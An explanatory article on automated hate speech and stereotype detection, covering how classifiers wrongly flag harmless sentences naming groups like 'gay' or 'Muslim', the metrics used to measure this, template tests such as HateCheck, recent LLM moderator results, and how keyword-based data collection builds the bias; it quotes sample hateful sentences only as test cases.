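# Hate speech detection, stereotype detection and the false flagging of identity terms

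## Hate speech, stereotypes and how a classifier's errors are counted

Hate speech detection is the use of software to find posts that attack people because of their race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or another such characteristic. Websites and social platforms rely on it because they receive far more text than human moderators can read. One of its long-standing mistakes is flagging harmless sentences that name a minority group. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early classifiers at Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary that builds tools against online abuse, gave unreasonably high scores for abusiveness to "I am a gay man". Fortune (2017) described the same problem with phrases like "I am a gay black woman" in Perspective, Jigsaw's public scoring service. Jigsaw itself has shown an example in which an announcement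 that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today scored 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A site that removes high-scoring posts silences the man who wrote the sentence, along with anyone else who wants to talk about being gay. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) call this over-moderation and cite research linking the wrongful removal of disability-related posts to self-censorship and withdrawal from platforms. The opposite error, under-moderation, occurs when the software lets an attack through. It harms the people under attack, who either put up with it or leave. Both errors can affect the same person, such as a gay man who has his own post removed and later reads an undetected attack on gay men.

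### Attack, rudeness and belief

Hate speech has no universal definition. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines it as communication that "attacks or uses pejorative or discriminatory language" about people on the basis of who they are. Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, the rulebook for Facebook, Instagram and Threads, is narrower and covers direct attacks on people, rather than concepts or institutions, on the basis of protected characteristics such as race, religious affiliation, disability and gender identity. Meta's rule therefore mostly excludes attacks on a religion's doctrine but may cover attacks on its followers. Both definitions include speech that attacks people because of a protected characteristic.

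Toxicity is a broader label. Dixon and colleagues define a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion. "You are an idiot and you can't read" is toxic, but it isn't hate speech, because it doesn't target anyone's race or religion. Hate speech can also contain no rude words. The research dataset ToxiGen, for example, includes a calm sentence claiming that people's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin. Researchers use the term "implicit hate" for hateful meaning expressed without slurs or open hostility. The two labels are easy to confuse. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective and describes a recurring pattern in which researchers ask about hate speech, answer with a toxicity score and never mention the difference.

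A stereotype is a generalised belief that members of a group share some trait. Social psychologists distinguish this belief from prejudice, which is a feeling, and discrimination, which is an act. Noba's teaching module *Prejudice, Discrimination, and Stereotyping* illustrates the difference with Margaret, an 80-year-old who competes in half-marathons. Someone who assumes that she is frail holds a stereotype, someone who thinks badly of her because they think badly of old people is prejudiced, and someone who leaves her out of a holiday for fear that she will move too slowly discriminates against her.

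Under this definition, a stereotype doesn't have to be hostile. *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing* (Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever, 2025) lists "Asian people are good at math" and "People with disabilities are always inspirational" alongside "Women are naturally bad at driving". Many stereotypes are both positive and negative. According to the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology, people judge groups by warmth and competence. Old people, for example, are commonly seen as warm but incompetent, and rich people as competent but cold. Cignarella and colleagues argue that even mild stereotypes limit the opportunities of the people they describe, and that catching them early could prevent open hate. For the second claim, they draw on the Pyramid of Hate, a diagram adapted from the Anti-Defamation League that shows violence growing out of unchallenged jokes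 and stereotypes but doesn't measure how often this happens.

Meta's rules allow most stereotypes. The company removes "harmful stereotypes", which it defines as dehumanising comparisons that have historically been used against particular groups. Its examples include Blackface and the claim that Jewish people control financial institutions. Another sentence from Cignarella and colleagues, "Latinos are always passionate and loud", does not seem to match anything on Meta's list.

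Nearly all stereotypes and many explicit attacks name a group. The word that names the group, such as "gay", "Muslim", "Black" or "women", is called an identity term. Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 by hand. "I am a gay man" states a fact about the speaker. "Gay men are always flamboyant" is a stereotype. "I hate all gay people" is an attack, and a post that quotes it in order to condemn it is counter-speech. All four contain "gay", so a program that relied on that word alone could not tell them apart. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves without hostility, make the same problem worse. Meta allows both reclaimed slurs and counter-speech where the speaker's intention is clear.

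The correct label also depends on the policy being applied. An earlier version of Meta's policy listed "I hate" among the barred expressions about protected groups, but the current list omits it. Any count of a classifier's errors therefore depends on which definition was used and who applied it.

### From labelled comments to a flag

A text classifier is trained on labelled examples. For the Jigsaw model, human raters marked 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or non-toxic. Training then adjusted the model's internal numbers until its output matched those labels as closely as possible. Such a model is never given the written definition that guided the raters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier has to infer the policy from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common and how they differ from the rest. Hutchinson's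 *Fairness matters* (2018) gives a similar account from Google, stating that Perspective scores comments by their similarity to comments that people have marked as toxic.

A single word shared by many toxic comments is one of the easiest patterns for a classifier to learn. "Gay" was several times as common in the toxic Wikipedia comments as in the comments overall, so the word alone helped predict the label. This type of model can take surrounding words into account, but Dixon and colleagues argue that it had too few harmless comments containing the word for training to penalise it when it ignored the context.

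A classifier gives each post a score, and its user chooses a threshold above which posts are flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless posts. Perspective's scores should not be read as probabilities because, as Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out, Jigsaw normalised them on a collection that was half toxic and half not. Toxic comments are much rarer in real discussions (9.6% of the Wikipedia test set), so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of such comments on a real site are abusive. Researchers nonetheless turned the scores into yes-or-no labels at thresholds such as 0.7, often without reporting the choice. Some of those results will soon be impossible to recheck because the service's last day is 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

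Moderators can instead use a large language model (LLM), a general text model that people can instruct in words. They give it the written policy and a post, and it returns a verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes this as a move from annotated datasets to prompts that guide the model directly. A site can then change its rules by editing a document, without retraining the model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a downloadable OpenAI model built for this task, developers can also read the reasoning behind each decision. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. It also says the reasoning takes enough time and computing power that it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content its internal version examines. A hateful post that the small classifiers miss therefore never reaches the model that has the policy.

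Moderation with an LLM can also keep the threshold. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) treats the LLM's task as estimating the probability that a post violates a policy, and acting on that probability requires a cut-off.

A written policy does not reliably stop a model from reacting to the word "gay". Neumann (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that rules in a prompt cannot completely control a model's behaviour. Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough*, attribute the problem to gaps in the policies, which rarely specify how to treat quoted abuse or a community's own slang. They argue that where the policy gives no guidance, the model often relies on associations between keywords and abuse from its original training. The earlier studies they cite for this, including the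 one by Dixon and colleagues, examined older trained classifiers. But in Badhe and Tiwari's own experiments with LLMs, adding a short list of rules and exceptions reduced false flags, which suggests that the explanation applies to LLMs too.

### Four ways to score the same classifier

Some invented numbers show how the errors are counted and how a summary can hide them. Suppose that a site receives 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 contain the word "Muslim" and 9,000 the word "Canadian". Careful reviewers find 300 hateful posts in the first group and 200 in the second. The base rate, meaning the share of posts that are hateful, is thus 30% in one group and about 2% in the other. A classifier with one threshold for everybody then produces these results:

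| | "Muslim" posts | "Canadian" posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, flagged | 270 | 160 | 430 |
| Hateful, missed | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Harmless, flagged | 140 | 88 | 228 |
| Harmless, passed | 560 | 8,712 | 9,272 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 1% | 2.4% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Precision | 66% | 65% | 65% |
| Accuracy | 83% | 98.6% | 97% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that the classifier flags. It is 20% for "Muslim" posts (140 out of 700) and 1% for "Canadian" posts (88 out of 8,800). The false negative rate is the share of hateful posts that the classifier misses, which is 30 out of 300 for "Muslim" posts and 40 out of 200 for "Canadian" ones. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, which is 270 out of 410 for "Muslim" posts and 160 out of 248 for "Canadian" ones. Accuracy is the share of all posts that the classifier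 gets right.

The site could truthfully advertise 97% accuracy, but a program that flagged nothing would reach 95%. The accuracy figure also doesn't show that a harmless post about Muslims is twenty times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a harmless post about Canadians. Posts with the word "Muslim" make up a tenth of the traffic but 61% of the wrong flags.

Less obviously, precision also fails to show the gap. The "Muslim" posts contain so many real attacks, which are correctly flagged, that wrong flags make up almost the same share of all flags in both groups. An auditor who compared only precision would conclude that the classifier treats the groups alike.

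The false negative rate, by contrast, is lower for Muslims, because the classifier misses a smaller share of the attacks on them. This is expected if the word itself raises the scores of hateful and harmless posts alike. If the threshold were raised for everyone, the classifier would flag fewer of the 140 harmless posts, but it would also miss more attacks on both groups.

Two published false positive rates may not be comparable even if they have the same name. Badhe and Tiwari define two versions for posts associated with a protected group. The first is the share of posts wrongly placed in the most serious category, and its denominator includes posts that break some lesser rule. The second covers only posts that break no rule and counts any flag as an error. A classifier that mistakes ordinary insults for hate speech would do badly on the first but could still do well on the second.

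### A biased model and an unfair use

All of these figures describe a model and don't measure its effects on people. Dixon and colleagues distinguish the two. They point out that every toxicity classifier has an intended bias, because it is meant to score toxic comments higher than others. Its bias is unintended when it performs better on comments about some groups than on comments about others. They set out to measure a narrower case, identity term bias, in which performance varies with the identity terms a comment contains. They use "unfairness" only for harmful effects on people, which depend on how a site uses the scores.

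A model that gives high scores to any comment containing the word "gay" affects people differently depending on how a site uses the scores. If the site deletes every comment above a threshold, the bias harms people who want to write about being gay. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments that mention gay people appear sooner and everyone else's are delayed. If the site holds all the comments back and publishes them in one batch, the bias may make no difference to any author.

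Dixon and colleagues offer these as thought experiments, but developers have reported a real use of Perspective that also harms people. Some AI companies have run it over the text they collect to train language models and dropped whatever it flagged. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) argue that this removes a disproportionate amount of writing by and about the communities that Perspective over-flags, and leaves the models worse at understanding them. The people affected may never have posted a comment on a site that used Perspective.

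Researchers use different methods to study different aspects of these errors. A test that swaps "gay" for "straight" in an otherwise identical sentence shows whether the word changes the score, but not how often such sentences appear on a real site. Studies of training data trace where the association between the word and hate speech came from, and experiments with the people who label posts show how their beliefs and instructions affect the labels. Counts of texts labeled as both hate speech and stereotypes show how much the two categories overlap, and training one detector with the other's labels shows what happens when developers treat the categories as interchangeable. Audits of working moderation systems come closest to measuring what users experience, but auditors can rarely look inside the system to find the cause of an error. To learn what reduces false flags, researchers have to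 change the data, the model or its instructions and measure the errors again.

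## Tests that change only the identity term

A template test checks whether one word, such as "gay", is enough to change a classifier's output. Researchers write sentence frames with a blank, label each frame as harmless or abusive, and fill the blank with every identity term on a list. "I am Canadian" and "I am gay" come from the same frame, so if a classifier flags only one of them, the identity term must be the reason.

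Dixon and colleagues built a version that several later studies reused. They put their 51 terms into harmless frames such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and toxic frames such as "I hate all [term]", which gave them about 77,000 sentences. Every term appears in the same frames, and half the sentences for each term are toxic. On a real site, comments about gay people may differ from comments about Canadians in topic, tone and length as well as in the identity term, and an auditor has to work out which of these differences raised the score.

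### Error rates for each term

Dixon and colleagues measured the false positive rate for the whole test and for each term separately, and then added up the differences:

$$\text{False positive equality difference} = \sum_{t \in T} \left| FPR - FPR_t \right|$$

Here T is the list of terms, FPR is the false positive rate on all the harmless sentences, and FPR with the subscript t is the rate on harmless sentences containing the term t. Suppose a test has three terms with the same number of harmless sentences each, and a classifier wrongly flags 5% of the sentences for the first term, 10% for the second and 30% for the third. Its overall false positive rate is 15%. The rates for the three terms differ from this by 10, 5 and 15 percentage points, so the sum is 0.30. A matching formula uses false negative rates.

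A sum of zero means only that the classifier makes the mistake equally often for every term. A program that flagged every harmless sentence in the test would also get zero. The sum also leaves out the direction of the differences. Rates of 25%, 20% and 0% produce the same 0.30, although all the wrong flags are then on sentences about two of the three groups. And because the sum grows with the number of terms, results from lists of different lengths aren't comparable.

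The published figure for Jigsaw's original classifier, 74.13, is probably the total for ten runs, since Dixon and colleagues trained each model ten times. A single model tested on 51 terms can't score above 51, because no term can differ from the overall rate by more than 1. If the figure is a total, a typical run scored about 7.4, and terms differed from the overall rate by roughly 15 percentage points on average. *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh, 2022) reports a similar score, 7.69, for a single, newer model on a later edition of the same test.

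They then reworded the frames without changing their meaning. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [term]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [term]". The sum for false positives fell by 25%, to 5.78, and the sum for false negatives more than doubled, from 1.22 to 2.77. False positives still varied more between terms than false negatives did, but the size of the gap depended heavily on phrasing. One frame also supplied 72,000 of the 75,700 sentences they used, so even a test this large can consist almost entirely of one sentence with different words filled in.

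Rewording a test still affects current models, though not always in the same way. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reworded a test of bias about places to check whether either of two commercial models looked unbiased only under the published wording, and found that neither did. But in one version of the test, reversing the rating scale raised GPT-6 Luna's refusals to rate local people's intelligence from 10% to 61%.

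### Scores that are too high for a whole group

Error rates depend on the threshold, which Dixon and colleagues set at the point where a model's false positive and false negative rates on ordinary Wikipedia comments were equal. The area under the curve, or AUC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless text gets a lower score than a randomly chosen toxic one. The AUC is 1 for a model that always ranks the two correctly and 0.5 for one that scores texts at random.

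AUC within a single group can be excellent even when all of the group's scores are too high. Suppose harmless sentences about gay people score 0.7 and toxic ones 0.9, while harmless sentences about Canadians score 0.1 and toxic ones 0.6. The ranking is perfect within each group, so both AUCs are 1. But any threshold low enough to catch the toxic sentences about Canadians also flags every harmless sentence about gay people. Dixon and colleagues illustrated this with simulated scores for comments containing "tall", "average" or "short". The AUC was 0.93 for each word but only 0.79 for all comments together, because the "short" comments scored too high.

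Their first remedy, pinned AUC, turned out to vary with the share of toxic comments in each group. In *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) proposed three AUCs that don't have this problem. Each compares harmless and toxic texts drawn from a different combination of the group and the "background", meaning all texts that don't mention the group.

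| Measure | Harmless texts | Toxic texts | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | About the group | About the group | The model can't separate harmless from toxic texts about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | About the group | Background | Harmless texts about the group score too high, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Background | About the group | Toxic texts about the group score too low, so false negatives are likely |

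Borkan and colleagues ran the first version of Perspective's toxicity model on the template sentences. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC was 1.0, so the model could separate attacks on gay people from harmless sentences about them. The BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time. The BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 1.0 for "straight".

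A smaller shift in scores can leave all three AUCs close to 1. "Black" had a BPSN AUC of 0.99, yet harmless sentences containing it scored higher than other harmless sentences about three times in four. Borkan and colleagues measure such shifts with the average equality gap, which compares harmless texts that contain the term with other harmless texts, and does the same for toxic texts. Such a shift need not cause any errors at a well-chosen threshold, but a site with a low threshold could wrongly flag more posts that contain the word.

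They also applied the measures to real comments. Crowd workers rated 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity. For 450,000 of these, they also recorded which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities the comment mentioned. Human readers can recognise that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people, which a search for identity terms would miss. The real comments showed more bias than the templates did, and broadly the same groups were most affected. The bias was greatest in comments of under 100 characters. In the first Perspective model, the scores of short harmless comments about gay people overlapped almost completely with the scores of toxic ones.

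So for these two Perspective models, the artificial sentences understated the problem. But the measures used on real comments depend on the human labels being correct. If raters labeled harmless comments about gay people as toxic, a classifier that agreed with them would look accurate.

### Swapping words in real comments

Researchers can also change the identity term in a real comment. The sentences are then natural, and they need no new labels as long as both versions deserve the same score. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) began with a simple pair. Their toxicity model gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. "Muslim" in the same sentence scored 0.46, "Jewish" 0.28 and "Christian" 0.04.

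One test swapped other identity terms into each comment and averaged the absolute change in score. It used only very short comments, because a swap in a long one often produces nonsense. The average change was 0.14 for harmless comments from an internet forum and 0.18 for harmless template sentences. A change of 0.14 can push many borderline comments over a threshold.

The two versions of a sentence don't always deserve the same score, though. "That's so gay" is a familiar insult, while "That's so straight" is not. "Black power" and "white power" differ by one word but have different histories. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals and warn that a classifier forced to treat them alike may fail the more vulnerable group. They expected fewer of these pairs among harmless comments, so they concentrated on harmless comments.

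Stereotype detectors are especially hard to test by changing only the identity term. "Asian people are good at math" repeats a widespread belief, but the same sentence about Canadians does not. A detector should label the two sentences differently, so different labels would not be evidence of bias.

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, applied the idea to the names of famous people. Their toxicity model scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. For a larger test, they took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a "he" or "she" in each with the names of controversial public figures. The highest and lowest scores for the same comment were about 0.1 apart on average.

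Depending on the threshold, changing the name could switch the label of roughly 10% to 40% of the comments labelled toxic. Scores moved most in comments with few other signs of toxicity. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some names carry meaning that a model should take into account, since comparing someone to Hitler is different from comparing them to Gandhi. They argue that a pattern of differences across a large collection of comments is still evidence of bias, even if a single difference is not.

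### HateCheck

Dixon and colleagues' frames are either plainly friendly or plainly abusive. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) extended the method to sentences that are harder to classify. To find out what moderation systems get wrong, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Several interviewees worried that these systems flag counter-speech.

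HateCheck contains 3,728 short English test cases, divided into 29 types called functions. Eighteen functions cover hateful content, including threats, slurs and attacks with disguised spelling. The other 11 cover non-hateful content that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants" as a counterpart to "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates filled in with the name of one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged every case, and Röttger and colleagues dropped any for which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

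They tested four classifiers. Two were copies of BERT, a Google language model, that they had trained on different collections of tweets. The other two were commercial products, Perspective (using its "identity attack" score with a threshold of 0.5) and SiftNinja (from the moderation company Two Hat). The table gives the share of non-hateful cases that each classifier wrongly flagged, calculated from the published accuracy figures.

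| Type of non-hateful sentence | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, such as "I live with two [group]" | 79% | 41% | 16% | 0% |
| Positive, such as "I love [group]" | 78% | 47% | 46% | 0% |
| Negated hate, such as "No [group] deserves to die" | 87% | 88% | 96% | 4% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 60% | 67% | 72% | 81% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 73% | 67% | 84% | 20% |
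| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 71% | 70% | 82% | 21% |

SiftNinja's figures are low, but it also missed 91% of the hateful cases. Perspective caught 90% of them and was by far the best classifier overall. However, it flagged nearly half of the friendly sentences about the seven groups and almost all the sentences that rejected violence against them. It also flagged all 51 reclaimed uses of three slurs, one racial and two anti-gay. Röttger and colleagues concluded that the classifiers had partly learned simple keyword rules, such as that slurs are always hateful.

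The BERT models' accuracy also varied across groups. The one trained on 25,000 tweets classified 35% of the cases about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% for every other group. The other classified only 37% correctly for disabled people. Perspective classified about 80% correctly for all seven groups, though it wrongly flagged many harmless sentences about each of them. HateCheck can be used to compare a classifier's accuracy across targeted groups. But it has no equivalent cases about men, straight people or Christians, so it can't test the original complaint that "gay" raises a score more than "straight" does.

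Röttger and colleagues also caution that good results on HateCheck show only that a classifier lacks the weaknesses they tested for. The test sentences average nine words, contain no sarcasm and come without any earlier conversation. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

By 2025, some LLMs handled the simplest sentences much better. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) reported that Llama-3, a downloadable model from Meta, got 8% of the neutral identity statements and 15% of the positive ones wrong. Llama-3 still misclassified 71% of the reclaimed slurs and 94% of the counter-speech that quoted hate. Two other models, Mistral and Flan-T5, misclassified 77% and 85% of that counter-speech. Most of the remaining errors on harmless text therefore involved sentences that contained hateful words and were harmless only because of their context.

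### Identical sentences and current LLMs

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran HateCheck on four commercial LLMs from Chinese developers in September 2026: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They asked each model for a label, a confidence score and a brief reason. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hateful cases caught and the share of harmless cases left unflagged, was between 0.953 and 0.966, so no model flagged more than about 9% of the harmless cases.

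They then looked for differences between groups. HateCheck can't be used for this as it stands, because some of its cases exist for only a few groups. Reclaimed slurs are the main example. Wang and Song therefore kept only the 421 frames that HateCheck fills with all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 are not. For each group g, they calculated an excess error:

$$\Delta_g = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{f \in F} \left( e_{fg} - \frac{1}{6} \sum_{h \neq g} e_{fh} \right)$$

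F is the set of frames, and e is 1 if the model gets frame f wrong for a group and 0 otherwise. For each frame, the formula subtracts the average error for the other six groups from the error for group g, then averages the differences across frames. If a model misses an attack on women but catches the same attack on the other six groups, the frame adds 1 to the women's total. If it misses all seven versions, the frame adds nothing, because the sentence was hard regardless of the group. Wang and Song calculated the figure separately for hateful frames, where errors are misses, and harmless frames, where errors are false flags.

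#### False flags

GLM's bias looked more serious on the full set of cases than on the 96 shared frames, where only the identity term changed. On the full set, it wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful cases about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of its 13 wrong flags in the Black group were on reclaimed slurs. On the shared frames, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 7.8). Most of the other gaps in false flags also shrank towards zero on these frames.

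The remaining 3.6 points can't come from reclaimed slurs, since the shared frames don't include any. GLM may have a small bias against the group's name itself, but the difference is only three or four sentences out of 96, too few to measure it well. The flags on reclaimed slurs are also real errors. Wang and Song's comparison shows that they result from how a group uses language, not from the group's name alone. The distinction makes no difference to a Black user who loses a post, but it affects the remedy, because more harmless training sentences containing "Black" would probably do little for a model whose errors come from reclaimed slurs.

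MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 counter-speech cases that quote hate (16%), compared with 84% for Perspective in 2020. Its explanations for these errors often identified the sentence as a quotation. The errors were spread evenly across the groups.

#### Missed attacks on women

The gaps in missed attacks remained. Hy4 missed attacks on women more often than attacks on other groups, by 8.3 percentage points. DeepSeek's gap was 4.4 points, and both confidence intervals were well above zero. GLM had a smaller gap of 1.6 points, and MiniMax had no clear gap. Hy4 missed 32 of the 325 attacks when they named women, or about 10%, compared with an average of less than 2% when they named other groups. One of the sentences it missed was "Women are just so sickening."

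The models' explanations may indicate what went wrong. Hy4 allowed "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. Wang and Song used keyword patterns to search for this contrast and found it in 22 of 30 frames for Hy4 and 9 of 16 for DeepSeek. They acknowledge that an LLM's explanation is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, so the reasons the models gave may not be the actual causes.

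Some of these frames may not mean the same thing for every group. "Woman" is an everyday way to refer to a particular person, but "trans person" usually isn't. Someone who says "I really am just going to murder that woman" may be using the word only to identify her, while "that trans person" draws attention to the victim's gender identity. DeepSeek classified the sentence about the woman as a threat to an individual that did not target her for being a woman. This reading is defensible, though it counts as an error in HateCheck. "Women are just so sickening" isn't ambiguous in this way, so ambiguity can explain only part of the gap.

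Wang and Song next added to the prompt HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex among the protected characteristics. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6. The definition may have helped a little, but neither change was statistically significant and the gap remained. But the definition mentions national origin and not immigration status, and Hy4 missed 13 attacks on immigrants that it had previously caught, on the grounds that immigrants weren't on the list. Its excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

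Asking a person to check the cases a model is unsure about would not solve the problem either. The models were no less confident in their errors about women than in their errors about other groups, and 84% of MiniMax's errors came with a stated confidence of at least 0.9.

#### One definition and one language

HateCheck labels abuse as hate only if it targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one. All four LLMs gave the same wrong answer on 26 cases, about ten times as many as chance would predict. Twenty-four of these were abuse of individuals or of unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." A site that bans toxic comments would want to flag that sentence. The models apparently applied a broader definition of hate speech than HateCheck does, so part of their measured error comes from this difference in definition.

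The sentences are also all in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the test to ten other languages but dropped reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalent. The multilingual version therefore lacks one of the two types of harmless text that LLMs still handle worst.

The models may also have been trained on HateCheck, whose cases and labels have been public for years. This would raise a model's accuracy on the test without making it better at classifying new posts. It would not explain why two models still did worse on attacks against women.

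### How far the 2026 result reaches

Contrary to a common assumption, the four LLMs Wang and Song tested are not much more likely to flag a simple harmless sentence if it names Muslims or gay people than if it names another frequently attacked group. Studies of BERT or early versions of Perspective therefore can't be used as evidence that current LLMs make that mistake.

The original problem could remain despite this result. All seven groups in the test are frequent targets of hate, so a model that was equally likely to flag sentences about any of them, and less likely to flag sentences about straight people and Christians, would show no excess error. The high overall accuracy limits how large such a bias could be on short, clear sentences, but not on real posts.

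Many classifiers in use are also older or smaller than the four LLMs. In a test with AI-written texts, *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that Perspective flagged 508 harmless texts about gay people, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives an example in which two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, flagged a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. A third, Gemma-2-9B, did not flag it. One sentence can't establish an error rate, but it shows that the mistake still occurs in some LLMs.

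Most detectors have no published test of this kind. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a systematic review by Aqsa Iftikhar and Ramesh Kumar Ayyasamy of 56 peer-reviewed studies of hate speech detection published between 2017 and 2025. Only 20 of them (35.7%) fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

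## How data collection and word lists tie identity terms to hate

Template tests can show that the word "gay" raises a classifier's score, but not why. Dixon and colleagues looked for the cause in the Wikipedia comments used to train Jigsaw's early model and found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

### How often a comment with "gay" was toxic

Bayes' rule turns these percentages into a more useful number, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic. The calculation also needs the overall share of toxic comments, which was 9.6% in the test set from the same collection:

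$$P(\text{toxic} \mid \text{gay}) = \frac{P(\text{gay} \mid \text{toxic}) \times P(\text{toxic})}{P(\text{gay})} = \frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

So about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic, six times the rate for all comments. The same calculation gives about 12% for "white", close to the average.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Share of comments with the term that were toxic (calculated) |
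|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% | 24% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

The last column is approximate. Rounding in the published percentages could move the figure for "gay" by ten points or more in either direction, and the figures for the rarest terms are based on very few comments. "Heterosexual" appeared in about 40 of the 127,820 training comments, so its rate depends on two or three toxic ones.

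### What a model learns from these comments

On these figures, about 640 training comments contained "gay", roughly 370 of them toxic and 270 harmless. During training, each toxic comment with "gay" raises the score the model gives the word, and each harmless one lowers it. The increases outnumber the decreases for "gay", whereas for "white" the decreases outnumber the increases by about seven to one. If the model used no other information, its most accurate score for any comment containing "gay" would be 0.58.

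That score is wrong for all 270 harmless comments, and the model could correct it by learning from the surrounding words. But those comments make up only 0.2% of the training set, so getting them wrong adds little to the total error that training minimizes. They are also phrased in many different ways, and a model can fit some of them individually without learning any general difference between a man describing himself and a stranger insulting him. Dixon and colleagues call the result overfitting.

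"I am a gay man" gets a high toxicity score because the other four words are common in comments of every kind, so the score depends mostly on "gay". In a long comment, dozens of ordinary words could offset the effect of "gay". This fits the finding that Perspective's bias was greatest in short comments. Toxic comments on Wikipedia also tended to be short, so brevity may have raised the score a little further.

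*Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) describes the Wikipedia collection as a random sample supplemented with comments by users whom the site had blocked for personal attacks. The association with "gay" therefore arose without a search for the word. Much of it probably reflects how abusive users wrote, although the added comments may have strengthened it. Many other datasets start from a keyword search, which can link a word to hate much more strongly.

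### Why researchers search by keyword

Random samples contain very little hate speech. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) puts abusive tweets at 0.1% to 3% of the total, depending on the type of abuse. At the lower rate, a team would have to label a million random tweets to find a thousand examples. With five judgments per tweet, the number Founta and colleagues collected, that would take five million judgments. Researchers therefore look for places where hate is more common, and a keyword search is the easiest way to find them.

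The search used to collect posts affects how strongly a dataset ties an identity term to hate. Suppose a site has 10,000 posts containing "Muslim", and 200 of them, or 2%, are hateful. If a team collects a random sample of these posts, about 2% of the sample will be hateful. A team that searches for "Muslim" together with "terrorism" might get 300 posts, 100 of them hateful. In the second team's dataset, a third of the posts containing "Muslim" are hateful, and almost all the harmless ones on the site are missing. A classifier trained on this dataset has little chance to learn how people normally use the word.

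### Three ways to collect tweets

For *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, Waseem and Hovy (2016) searched for tweets using 17 terms. Some were slurs, but others were phrases such as "islam terrorism", "arab terror" and "asian drive", or the word "immigrant". Another was "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. The searches returned 136,052 tweets over two months, and Waseem and Hovy labelled 16,914 of them as racist, sexist or neither.

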